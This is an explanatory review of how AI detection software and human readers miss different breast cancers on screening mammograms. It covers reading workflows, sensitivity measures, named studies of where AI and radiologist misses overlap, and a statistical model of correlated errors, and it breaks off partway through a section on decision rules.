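# AI Detection Support in Medical Screening When Reader and Algorithm Miss Different Lesions

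## How screening images are read and where AI enters

Cancer screening looks for disease in people who have no symptoms, so that treatment can start while a tumour is small. For breast cancer the usual test is a mammogram, a low-dose X-ray of the breast. The reader, a clinician who is usually a radiologist, decides from the images whether the woman needs further tests. Readers overlook some cancers that are visible on the images. AI detection software, which searches the same images for suspicious regions, also misses some, and not always the same ones. Whether a reader and an AI system together find more cancers than either alone depends on how much their misses overlap, whether the procedure for combining their answers keeps the correct one, and whether readers read differently once they can see what the software has marked.

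### One mammogram through a double-reading programme

The Dutch programme aims to invite women aged 50 to 75 every two years. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes how the images are taken and read. A radiographer compresses the breast between two plates and takes two images, one from top to bottom (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). Two views help because overlapping tissue in a flat X-ray image can hide a lesion or look like one. Readers look for masses, clusters of tiny calcium deposits, distortions in the tissue pattern, and dense areas in one breast that have no counterpart in the other. They also compare the images with any earlier mammograms, since a suspicious finding that has not changed is generally less worrying.

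Two radiologists independently assess the images within a day or two and assign each breast a category from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting scale. Category 1 means nothing abnormal, 2 means a benign finding, 4 means suspicious, 5 means highly suspicious, and 0 means the images are inconclusive. Categories 0, 4 and 5 lead to recall, an invitation to come back for more tests. If the radiologists disagree, one of them looks again and either decides whether to recall the person or passes the case to a third radiologist.

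This arrangement is called double reading, and arbitration settles the outcome. The rules for arbitration differ between countries. In Germany, suspicion from one reader is enough to convene a consensus conference with both readers and a head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). Norway holds a consensus meeting even when both readers want to recall. At most English centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision, so the two readings are not fully independent.

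A case in Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), *Why we still miss breast cancers*, shows how a second reading can catch a cancer that one reader misses. A 41-year-old woman's mammogram contained a subtle distortion, visible only in the top-to-bottom view. One reader did not report it, but the other did and recommended recall, and the biopsy found an invasive cancer. Recall usually begins with more imaging, such as extra mammographic views or ultrasound. If the suspicion persists, a doctor takes a tissue sample, and the pathology laboratory determines whether it is cancer.

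The United States has no national programme of this kind. A single radiologist usually reads each examination, and most examinations use tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices instead of one flat image. American readers recall about 10% of women, a rate that Gommers attributes partly to differences in screening practice and partly to fear of lawsuits over missed cancers. Adding AI to a single American reader therefore differs from adding it to a European pair, who already catch some of each other's misses.

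### Counting what screening finds and misses

In 2024, 874,391 women took part in the Dutch programme. RIVM's *Monitor Dutch breast cancer screening programme 2024* (2025), the official annual count, reports that readers recalled 20,002 of them (2.3%) and that 6,303 (0.72%) had cancer, so about two in three recalls were false alarms. Gommers adds that doctors diagnose roughly 2,200 further cancers a year within two years of a negative screen, so screening fails to find about one cancer in four. A cancer found after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer.

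Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reading flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reading clears. For 2021, the Dutch programme found 7,363 cancers and 2,410 interval cancers followed, giving a sensitivity of 75.3%. Specificity was 98.7%. The National Evaluation Team for Breast Cancer Screening's *National evaluation of breast cancer screening in the Netherlands* (2023) warns that sensitivity calculated this way understates the test's ability to detect cancer, because some fast-growing interval cancers were not yet detectable on the day of screening. In the studies that Gommers reviews, between 17% and 58% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram, and 14% to 35% counted as missed. The ranges are wide because reviewers must judge what counts as visible, and a reviewer who knows where the tumour later appeared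 will see more.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on how willing a reader is to recall patients. The reader judges how likely cancer is in each examination and recalls the patient if that likelihood passes some threshold. With a lower threshold, the reader finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. To compare how well readers distinguish cancer from healthy cases, whatever threshold they use, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all possible thresholds and take the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen healthy one.

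### Why readers miss visible cancers

Much of what researchers know about missed lesions comes from tracking readers' eyes. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) explains a scheme for classifying misses that Harold Kundel and colleagues developed with clinicians who searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In a search error, the reader's eyes never land on the lesion. In a recognition error, they land on it only briefly. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for a long time, or returns to it, but does not report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the cut-off between recognition and decision errors as 600 milliseconds of gaze near the nodule. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

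In about seven out of ten misses, the reader had looked at the nodule. The split between recognition and decision errors is less certain. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* notes that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time cut-off may misclassify some errors. The proportions also vary by lesion type. In tomosynthesis, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, missed calcifications were evenly divided between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mostly recognition errors.

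The distinction matters for AI because the errors have different remedies. A mark on the image can draw a reader's eyes to a spot they would have skipped. After a decision error, the reader has already examined the spot and judged it harmless, so a mark there is a contrary opinion that the reader may also reject. A cancer that a reader flags can still be dismissed at a consensus meeting, and *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* counts such cases as misinterpretations.

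Cancer is harder to detect when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference was not statistically significant.

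The usual explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. But the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings, since laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have pushed the result the other way. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, though its exact size is less certain.

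### What the software puts out

Computer-aided detection has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since the 1990s. The older programs looked for features that people had specified in advance, and they marked so many harmless spots that radiologists lost trust in them. Current systems learn their patterns from large sets of images. Most highlight suspicious regions, called AI marks, and give each a suspicion score, commonly from 1 to 100. The whole examination usually takes the score of its most suspicious region, and some products translate that score into a category such as low, intermediate or elevated. Scales vary between systems, and the one used in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, scores examinations from 1 to 10. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the trial treated 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate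 and 10 as high.

An AI system flags an examination when its score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists how 13 studies chose theirs. Some kept the vendor's default. An Australian simulation picked the score that would flag about 4% of examinations. A Danish simulation, in which AI replaced one of two readers, tried two thresholds on the same 257,671 examinations: a score of about 9.57 out of 10, chosen for sensitivity, and one of about 9.71, chosen for specificity. The higher threshold reduced recalls from 3.36% to 2.71% of women, and cancers found from 5.53 to 5.13 per 1,000. A cancer that an AI system "missed" is therefore often one that scored below a threshold that could have been set lower.

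### Four ways to bring AI into the reading

With concurrent support, the reader sees the AI marks and scores while interpreting the image. The software can affect the result only through the reader's judgement.

An independent AI reader produces its own result, which the human reader does not see before deciding. It can replace one of the two radiologists or join them as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which any examination the AI scored above a preset threshold went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had cleared it. Readers usually see the AI result at that stage. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the British GEMINI study, none of the ordinary readers could see the AI result. When they cleared an examination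 that the AI had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marked regions visible.

Triage uses the examination score to decide how many people read the images. Some schemes clear the lowest-scoring examinations without human reading, and a few also recall the highest-scoring ones automatically. In the more cautious MASAI trial, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists also saw AI marks on examinations with scores of 8 and above, after a first look without them, so the trial's results reflect the combined effect of triage and detection support.

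In the fourth arrangement, an alert appears after the radiologist's decision. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists read each examination first. If they judged it unsuspicious but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the region outlined, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it. Among 260,739 examinations, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also had some help from the software during the first reading, because it tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist, and the absence of a tag was also a hint. In the Dutch programme, a radiographer can mark a finding when taking the images, and a similar alert pops up if the radiologist then decides against recall.

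### Complementarity, automation bias and under-reliance

Suppose a reader finds 70 of 100 cancers and the AI finds 80, with equal numbers of false alarms. If the reader with AI support finds 75, the support has helped the reader, yet the AI would have done better alone. If together they find 85 with no more false alarms, they have achieved complementarity, which means doing better than the better of the two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) expresses this in terms of error: writing $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ for the errors of the human, the AI and the team, complementarity requires

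$$L_{HAI} < \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

This standard is hard to meet in practice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, covering many kinds of task, in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

Readers who use AI can make mistakes through automation bias, which means giving an automated answer too much weight. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. Conti and colleagues imagine a radiologist in a busy session who sees no AI marks on a mammogram, quickly signs it off as negative, and misses a small spiky mass that the software also missed. A commission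 error happens when people follow a wrong prompt, such as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of an AI mark on harmless tissue. Experimenters can measure both by deliberately giving wrong advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI output. For example, the AI might mark a faint cluster of calcifications that is an early cancer, and the reader might dismiss it as benign. Rejection alone does not prove under-reliance. In PRAIM, fewer than one in five of the alerts that radiologists *accepted* led to a cancer diagnosis, so many of the alerts they rejected were probably false.

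### What an enriched reader study can show

Reader behaviour is hard to study in ordinary screening because cancer is rare. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that 10,000 ordinary screening examinations contain about 50 cancers. Researchers therefore often run an enriched reader study, in which radiologists read a test set with a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening, with and without AI. Since the researchers know which women had cancer and can give every reader the same cases, they can attribute a change in performance to the AI with some confidence. They can also insert wrong AI answers and see which readers follow them. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's AI recommendations, quotes a typical result. Readers with AI support flagged 86% of the cancers, compared with 83% without it, and cleared 79% of the cancer-free cases, compared with 77%. Their AUC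 rose by 0.02, to 0.89, and they spent almost the same time on each examination.

Those figures do not carry over to a screening programme. At 77% specificity, Dutch readers would recall nearly a quarter of healthy women. Readers in a laboratory expect cancer and apply a different threshold, and no woman's care depends on their answer. AUC may carry over better, since Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work in which it stayed the same when the frequency of cancer changed. When a study plants AI errors, the software may be wrong far more often than it is in the clinic. Readers may then learn to distrust it during the session, and the study may understate how readily they would follow it in ordinary work.

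## Which cancers human readers miss and which AI misses

Researchers compare what readers and AI miss by running the software on old screening examinations. The radiologists' decisions are on file, and cancer registries show who was later diagnosed. The radiologists never saw the AI's output, so it cannot have influenced what they missed.

### Two sets of findings on the same mammograms

Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025, *AI as an independent second reader*) ran the commercial system Transpara on 42,236 mammograms that the Dutch programme took between September 2016 and August 2018. After four years of follow-up, they counted 580 of these examinations as positive. Double reading had found 291 of the cancers at the time. Another 102 were interval cancers, and 187 were what the researchers call future cancers, which were found later still. The table shows how many cancers of each type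 each reading method would have flagged. Some counts are calculated from percentages in Hall (2025, *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*).

| Cancers | One radiologist | AI alone | One radiologist or AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (291) | 261 | 221 | 282 | 291 |
| Interval (102) | 5 | 28 | 29 | 4 |
| Future (187) | 6 | 33 | 38 | 5 |
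| All (580) | 272 | 282 | 349 | 300 |

One radiologist and the AI found almost the same number of cancers, but often different ones. Both flagged 205, the radiologist alone flagged 67, the AI alone flagged 77, and neither flagged the remaining 231. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 158, so the misses overlapped more than expected by chance. Part of the excess must be tumours that were too small to see, or did not yet exist, at screening.

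Recalling every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged would have raised sensitivity from 51.7% with double reading to 60.2%, and recalls from 1,244 to 2,112 (2.9% to 5.0% of examinations). This would have detected 49 more cancers and caused 819 more false alarms, or about 17 false alarms for each extra cancer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because the double-reading figure counts recalls after the radiologists had settled their disagreements, while nobody reviewed the disagreements between radiologist and AI. A review would remove many of the false alarms but probably some of the cancers too, so the gain in sensitivity is best read as an upper limit at this threshold.

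A larger British study found a similar division. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, part of the AIMS research programme, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on examinations of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. Because British women are invited for screening every three years, the researchers followed the women for 39 months to include the next round. They counted 2,001 cancers: 876 screen-detected, 336 interval, and 789 that readers found only in the next round.

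The AI flagged 54.1% of these cancers, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI also recalled more women (6.5% compared with 5.5%), so a lower threshold explains some of its lead. The AI flagged 25.0% of the future interval cancers and 25.1% of the next-round cancers on images that the programme had cleared. Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI. Before arbitration, the human and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that the two humans had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found.

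Those figures probably overstate how much the AI's errors differ from those of human readers. At four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A second radiologist who read without that knowledge would also have found some of the 231. Arbitration panels also overrule some correct AI flags, including those on 93 cancers in a companion study, according to Xi and Golden (2026) in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*.

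The AI did best relative to the readers at a woman's first screen. It recalled 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found slightly more cancers, though the difference in cancers could be due to chance. At later screens it recalled more women than the readers, probably because it analyses only the four current images, while a radiologist can compare them with earlier ones after the first screen. The AI's lead was also larger for invasive and high-grade cancers than for low- and intermediate-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, and especially large for tumours of 20 to 30 mm.

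### Why readers look better on one group and AI on the other

In the Dutch table, the radiologist found clearly more of the screen-detected cancers, and the AI found clearly more of the interval cancers. Danish data show the same contrast. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader and the AI, at one of its two thresholds, each found 1,301 of 2,041 cancers. The reader found 1,262 screen-detected and 39 interval cancers, while the AI found 1,162 and 139. In a second Danish evaluation, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, AI flagged about three times as many interval cancers as first readers did, but fewer screen-detected ones.

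Much of the contrast between AI and human readers follows from how the cancers are labeled, so it is weak evidence that AI is especially good at finding interval cancers. A cancer counts as screen-detected because the original readers recalled the woman, and it becomes an interval cancer because they did not, or because the tests after recall found nothing. Any reader who played no part in the original decision, including another radiologist, would tend to flag fewer of the screen-detected cancers and more of the interval cancers than the original readers did. The numbers of cancers flagged only by AI or only by human readers are better evidence that the two make different errors, since they do not depend on how the cancers are grouped.

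Which cancers an AI system misses depends on the software's threshold and on the X-ray machines. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at 12 London sites without anyone acting on its output. With thresholds chosen from data about eight years old, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the thresholds after about two weeks. They had already seen in the older images that the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. A list of the cancers an AI system misses therefore describes one version of the software, at one setting, on particular equipment.

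### Cancers that AI overlooks

Woo, Song and colleagues (2025) at Korea University ran Lunit Insight MMG, another commercial system, on mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers diagnosed between 2014 and 2020. They counted a cancer as missed if the software failed to mark its precise location. The software missed 154 cancers, or 14%, as Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. This rate is far below those in the Dutch and British studies because the cancers in this sample were much easier to detect. Doctors had already diagnosed all of them, and more than 40% were rated BI-RADS 5, the highest category of suspicion.

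The AI missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, whose cells carry hormone receptors; 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which lack both hormone receptors and excess HER2 (a protein that drives growth); and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers. In RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, Song attributes the differences to how each type looks on a mammogram. HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications, and triple-negative ones tend to form bulkier masses, while luminal cancers are often subtler.

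The missed tumours were also smaller, with about 82% measuring 2 cm or less, compared with 61% of those the software found. Hall (2025), in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, adds that the women whose cancers were missed were younger (mean age 49.7 compared with 55.1) and that fewer of them had cancer in the armpit lymph nodes (18.2% compared with 31.1%). Most of the AI's misses were thus at the relatively early stage when screening is meant to find cancer.

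Could a radiologist have caught them? Three radiologists who did not know which cancers the software had missed sorted the cases into "actionable" and "under threshold". They judged 95 of the 154 actionable. Readers who did know then looked for the reason behind each of those 95 misses:

- In 56 cases, dense breast tissue overlapped the tumour. Dense tissue is white on a mammogram, as tumours are.
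- In 22 cases, the tumour lay outside the main glandular area. The commonest sites were the layer of fat behind the gland and the area beneath the areola, according to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*.
- In 12 cases, the only sign was a distortion of the tissue pattern.
- In 5 cases, the sign was a group of calcifications without a clear shape.

One of the 56 was a 42-year-old woman without symptoms who had an 11 mm mass with spiky edges. All three radiologists found it suspicious. The software gave it a low score and left it unmarked, which the researchers attributed to the dense tissue lying over it.

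AI has missed spiky masses more than once, which is odd from a radiologist's point of view because spiky edges are a classic sign of cancer. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, describes a set of 9,581 examinations in which Transpara scored seven cancers below the threshold and 61 above it. Six of the seven were spiky masses in dense breasts. A radiologist who relies on the absence of a mark could make an omission error and miss such a cancer too.

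### Cancers on which reader and AI disagree

The Korean study describes cancers that AI missed, but has no matching set of human misses. A small study by van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, compares the two directly. The team searched 1,829 examinations from earlier reader experiments for cancers on which human readers and the AI, again Lunit's software, disagreed. After exclusions, 26 cancers remained. The AI had missed 15 that at least one reader flagged, and had flagged 11 that at least one reader missed. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26 without knowing whether the AI or a reader had missed each one.

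The clearest difference between the groups was size. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that readers missed. The radiologists more often saw no lesion in the AI's misses (29% of ratings, compared with 16% for the readers' misses). They more often rated the readers' misses "very likely" malignant (32.5% compared with 19.5%) and more often saw suspicious calcifications in them (28.6% compared with 13.8%), but with so few cancers, neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Masses made up about 40% of the ratings in both groups.

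Readers sometimes missed large and fairly suspicious lesions, while the AI missed small and faint ones. Van Winkel and colleagues infer that the readers had mostly overlooked the cancers they missed, whereas the AI had detected the ones it missed but scored them below the threshold, in some cases only just. The inference about the AI is plausible because its scores can be checked. But nobody tracked the readers' eyes, so the claim that they overlooked the cancers is a guess, and in the chest X-ray work of Kundel and colleagues, readers had looked at most of the nodules they failed to report. Van Winkel and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may see calcifications and wrongly take them for benign, which would be an error of judgement.

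Readers missed only 11 cancers, and ten of those came from a single dataset collected in Padua. The 14 radiologists agreed poorly with one another. The files recorded only whether a woman had cancer, not where it was, so the researchers assumed it was where most of the radiologists indicated.

Still, the finding about calcifications has some support. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, from 2022, describes 27 cancers that readers missed but AI located correctly on the earlier mammograms. Calcifications were the most common finding. This fits the low miss rate for HER2-enriched cancers in the Korean study.

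Dense tissue hides tumours from both human readers and AI, and these studies give no good reason to trust one over the other in dense breasts. Density was the leading reason for AI misses in the Korean study, but over 70% of the women in that study had dense breasts. In the study of disagreements, the cancers that readers missed were in denser breasts than those that AI missed. In the Dutch screening data, the performance of one radiologist plus AI did not differ significantly between density categories.

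### Cancers that are hard for both

In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI also misses the cancers that radiologists miss. They studied 729 cancers from Australia's double-reading screening programme. Two radiologists had reported each woman's earlier examination as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed those earlier images and labelled a cancer "missed" if it was visible but the original readers had not acted on it. About a quarter of the cancers met this definition.

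Jiang and colleagues tested two research models, GMIC and GLAM, after retraining them on Australian images. Their sensitivities were 83.0% and 79.8% for the missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% for cancers that screening had detected without an earlier miss. In a separate test, two radiologists each drew boxes around the tumours in 856 cases. Both models found fewer of the cancers in cases where the radiologists' boxes agreed less.

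Cancers that are harder for human readers therefore tend to be harder for AI too, but the relation is loose. Detection fell by about seven percentage points, and both models still found roughly four out of five of the cancers that two radiologists had missed. The gap between the two groups of cancers is more useful than the absolute figures, which are a poor guide to ordinary screening because the models were tuned on a collection in which half of the cases had cancer.

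Song told RSNA that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed in the Korean study. In Sarah Verboom's Dutch study of a different reading scheme, radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was uncertain, as Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

Tumour subtype may be another shared difficulty. In the Korean study, AI missed luminal cancers most often. Such cancers were also common among those that human readers missed in the 2022 study, where 23 of 27 (85%) had oestrogen receptors. According to Song, about 70% of all breast cancers are hormone-receptor-positive, so 85% is only a modest excess and could be due to chance in so small a sample. The figures don't suggest that readers make up for the AI's weakness on this subtype.

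### A flag on the right breast but the wrong spot

Most large studies count the AI as correct if it flags a woman who has cancer. This is too generous, because a flag unrelated to the tumour still falls on the correct breast about half the time. If the clinic then examines a harmless spot, it may send the woman home with her cancer undetected.

Kelly and colleagues checked whether the AI had marked the correct location at the two services where staff had outlined the tumours. They counted a match when the overlap between the AI's box and the outlined tumour was more than a tenth of the total area the two covered, and a breast radiologist reviewed borderline cases. The AI marked the correct breast for 88.0% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the correct lesion for only 58.1%. If the 58.1% holds for all five services, the AI located about one interval cancer in seven, and the headline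 figure of one in four overstates what it could have contributed. For next-round cancers, the share marked at the correct lesion was 53.1%.

The proportion of interval cancers that AI detects varies between systems and types of image. In a study described in The ASCO Post article *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis*, an AI system correctly located almost a third of interval cancers on tomosynthesis images.

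Human readers, too, can flag the correct breast but the wrong lesion. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared a commercial system with 1,258 NHS readers on a test set of 1,200 breasts. When the researchers required the correct lesion and not just the correct breast, the AI's AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.929, and the readers' AUC fell further, from 0.878 to 0.851. Old screening records cannot show how often this happens in practice, because readers in the British programme do not routinely mark lesions digitally. AIMS could apply the stricter test only to the AI.

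### Cancers that nobody flagged

When both the reader and the AI clear a woman, she has no further tests, and any cancer they missed goes undetected until it causes symptoms or a later screen finds it. Measured sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how long researchers follow the women. In AIMS, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when researchers counted only screen-detected cancers. With 39 months of follow-up, the same AI output had a sensitivity of 54.1%.

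Human readers also find a smaller share of cancers when future cancers are counted. In the study by Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues, Dutch double reading found 74% of screen-detected and interval cancers, close to the programme's official figure for 2021, but 52% when future cancers were included. The shorter count leaves out cancers that were visible but missed, while the longer one includes even more tumours that nobody could have detected on the day. Percentages from studies with different follow-up periods are therefore not directly comparable.

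### False positives that turn out to be cancer

Lesions that only the radiologist or only the AI flagged are the hardest to judge. If the radiologist flagged the lesion, the woman was recalled, and a biopsy could show within weeks whether it was cancer. If only the AI flagged it in a retrospective study, nobody examined her, so the flag counts as a false alarm unless a cancer appears during follow-up.

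Recalling everyone whom one radiologist or the AI flagged would have produced 1,830 recalls without a screen-detected cancer. In 67 of these, or 3.7%, cancer came to light during the four years, and the delay may have mattered a great deal for those women. Suzanne van Winkel told Radboudumc, the hospital where she works, that such a false positive often shows up as a tumour on a later scan, but 3.7% is too low for "often". The paper's more careful wording, which Radiology Business quotes in *AI as a second reader outperforms radiologists*, is that "part of these findings" later proved malignant.

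The difference in checking also affects which cancers human readers and the AI each seem to find. Of the 61 interval and future cancers that the AI flagged in the Dutch study, 57 (93%) were invasive by the time doctors diagnosed them. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* gives a lower figure for the screen-detected cancers, 194 of 291 (67%). The researchers take this as a sign that the AI picks out cancers that matter. But those 61 tumours had months or years longer to grow before anyone measured them. A slow-growing lesion that the AI flagged but that never caused trouble would not be among the 61, though a biopsy might well have led to a cancer diagnosis.

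For the same reason, the study cannot settle whether AI would add to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The researchers argue that it would not, because the extra cancers they counted all came to light later anyway. This holds for those cancers, but in live screening radiologists would also biopsy some of the AI's other findings, and some of these could be cancers that had not come to light within four years.

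A prospective study can shorten the wait by acting on the AI's flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that enrolled women at six German sites from August 2023 to February 2024. Every examination with the software's top risk score of 10 went to a consensus conference, much as in ScreenTrustCAD. If the conference recalls the woman, further tests can settle whether the AI was right, but if it dismisses the flag, only follow-up can show whether there was a cancer.

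## How much two independent readers can gain from different errors

If a reader and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer, simple arithmetic gives the number of extra cancers they find together.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 70 of them have cancer, close to the Dutch rate. A reader with a sensitivity of 75% finds, on average, 52.5 of the cancers and misses 17.5. An AI with a sensitivity of 80% finds 56 and misses 14. These sensitivities are round numbers chosen for convenience.

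### The joint miss rate

If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the AI misses a fifth of the cancers that the reader missed, just as it misses a fifth of all cancers. Both then miss 3.5 of the 70. If the misses are related, the calculation needs a second term:

$$m_{RA} = m_R\,m_A + \mathrm{cov}$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_A$ are the miss rates of the reader and the AI, and $m_{RA}$ is the share of cancers that both miss. The covariance is the difference between the actual share and the share that chance alone would produce. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this formula to an earlier generation of mammography software. Covariances are hard to interpret directly, so it helps to express them through a correlation $\rho$:

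$$\mathrm{cov} = \rho\sqrt{m_R(1-m_R)\,m_A(1-m_A)}$$

In the example, the square root is 0.173, so a correlation of 0.4 gives a covariance of 0.069 and a joint miss rate of 11.9%. About 8.3 cancers are then missed by both. With complete overlap, the reader misses every cancer that the AI misses, and 14 are missed by both. The correlation is then 0.87, and it cannot reach 1 because the reader misses more cancers than the AI does.

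In practice, the two readers' misses overlap substantially. The Dutch counts by van Winkel, Peters and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.5, which would leave 9.6 cancers undetected in the example.

### Why separate work does not make errors unrelated

Two parties who work separately can still make related errors. Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would have unrelated failures. To protect a critical system against programming mistakes, a manufacturer can have two teams write the same program without contact and run both versions. If each version fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million uses.

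In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases to see whether the versions would fail independently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some single versions were more reliable than some groups.

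Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered an explanation in 1985: some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate for unrelated failures. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise. The two programs fail independently on any particular input. But when the input is unknown, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

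Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. With a reader and an AI in place of the two methods, the joint miss rate becomes

$$E[\theta_R\theta_A] = E[\theta_R]\,E[\theta_A] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_R,\theta_A).$$

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. If the AI does well on the cancers that readers find hard and worst on those they find easy, the pair misses fewer cancers than it would if their misses were unrelated. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but whether it holds for a given pair has to be measured.

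Suppose 50 of the 70 cancers in the example are plain and 20 are subtle. The reader misses 7% of the plain ones and 70% of the subtle ones, and the AI misses 4% and 60%. Their overall sensitivities are still 75% and 80%. Within each group, the reader's misses are unrelated to the AI's, yet on average they miss 8.5 of the same cancers, nearly all of them subtle. Variation in difficulty alone produces a correlation of about 0.4 between their misses.

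If the AI instead misses 24% of the plain cancers but only 10% of the subtle ones, its sensitivity is still 80%, but only 2.2 cancers are missed by both the reader and the AI.

Breast density is one source of shared difficulty. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, compared radiologists with a commercial AI system on mammograms from Stockholm. The radiologists' AUC fell from 0.924 for the least dense breasts to 0.783 for the densest, and the AI's fell from 0.953 to 0.859.

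Strigini and colleagues advised developers that software that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it is much worse at detecting most others. They illustrated this with invented figures, in a model where the reader sees the software's marks. Nine in ten cancers were easy and one in ten difficult, and readers using the software missed 18.9% of all cancers. Reducing the software's misses on easy cancers tenfold lowered this only to 18.7%, because readers did almost as well on those cancers when the software failed. The same reduction on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%.

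### Three rules and their false alarms

A programme needs a rule for turning two answers into one decision. Under the either rule, it recalls a woman if the reader or the AI flags her. Under the both rule, it recalls her only if both do. With $s_R$ and $s_A$ for the two sensitivities, the rules have sensitivities of

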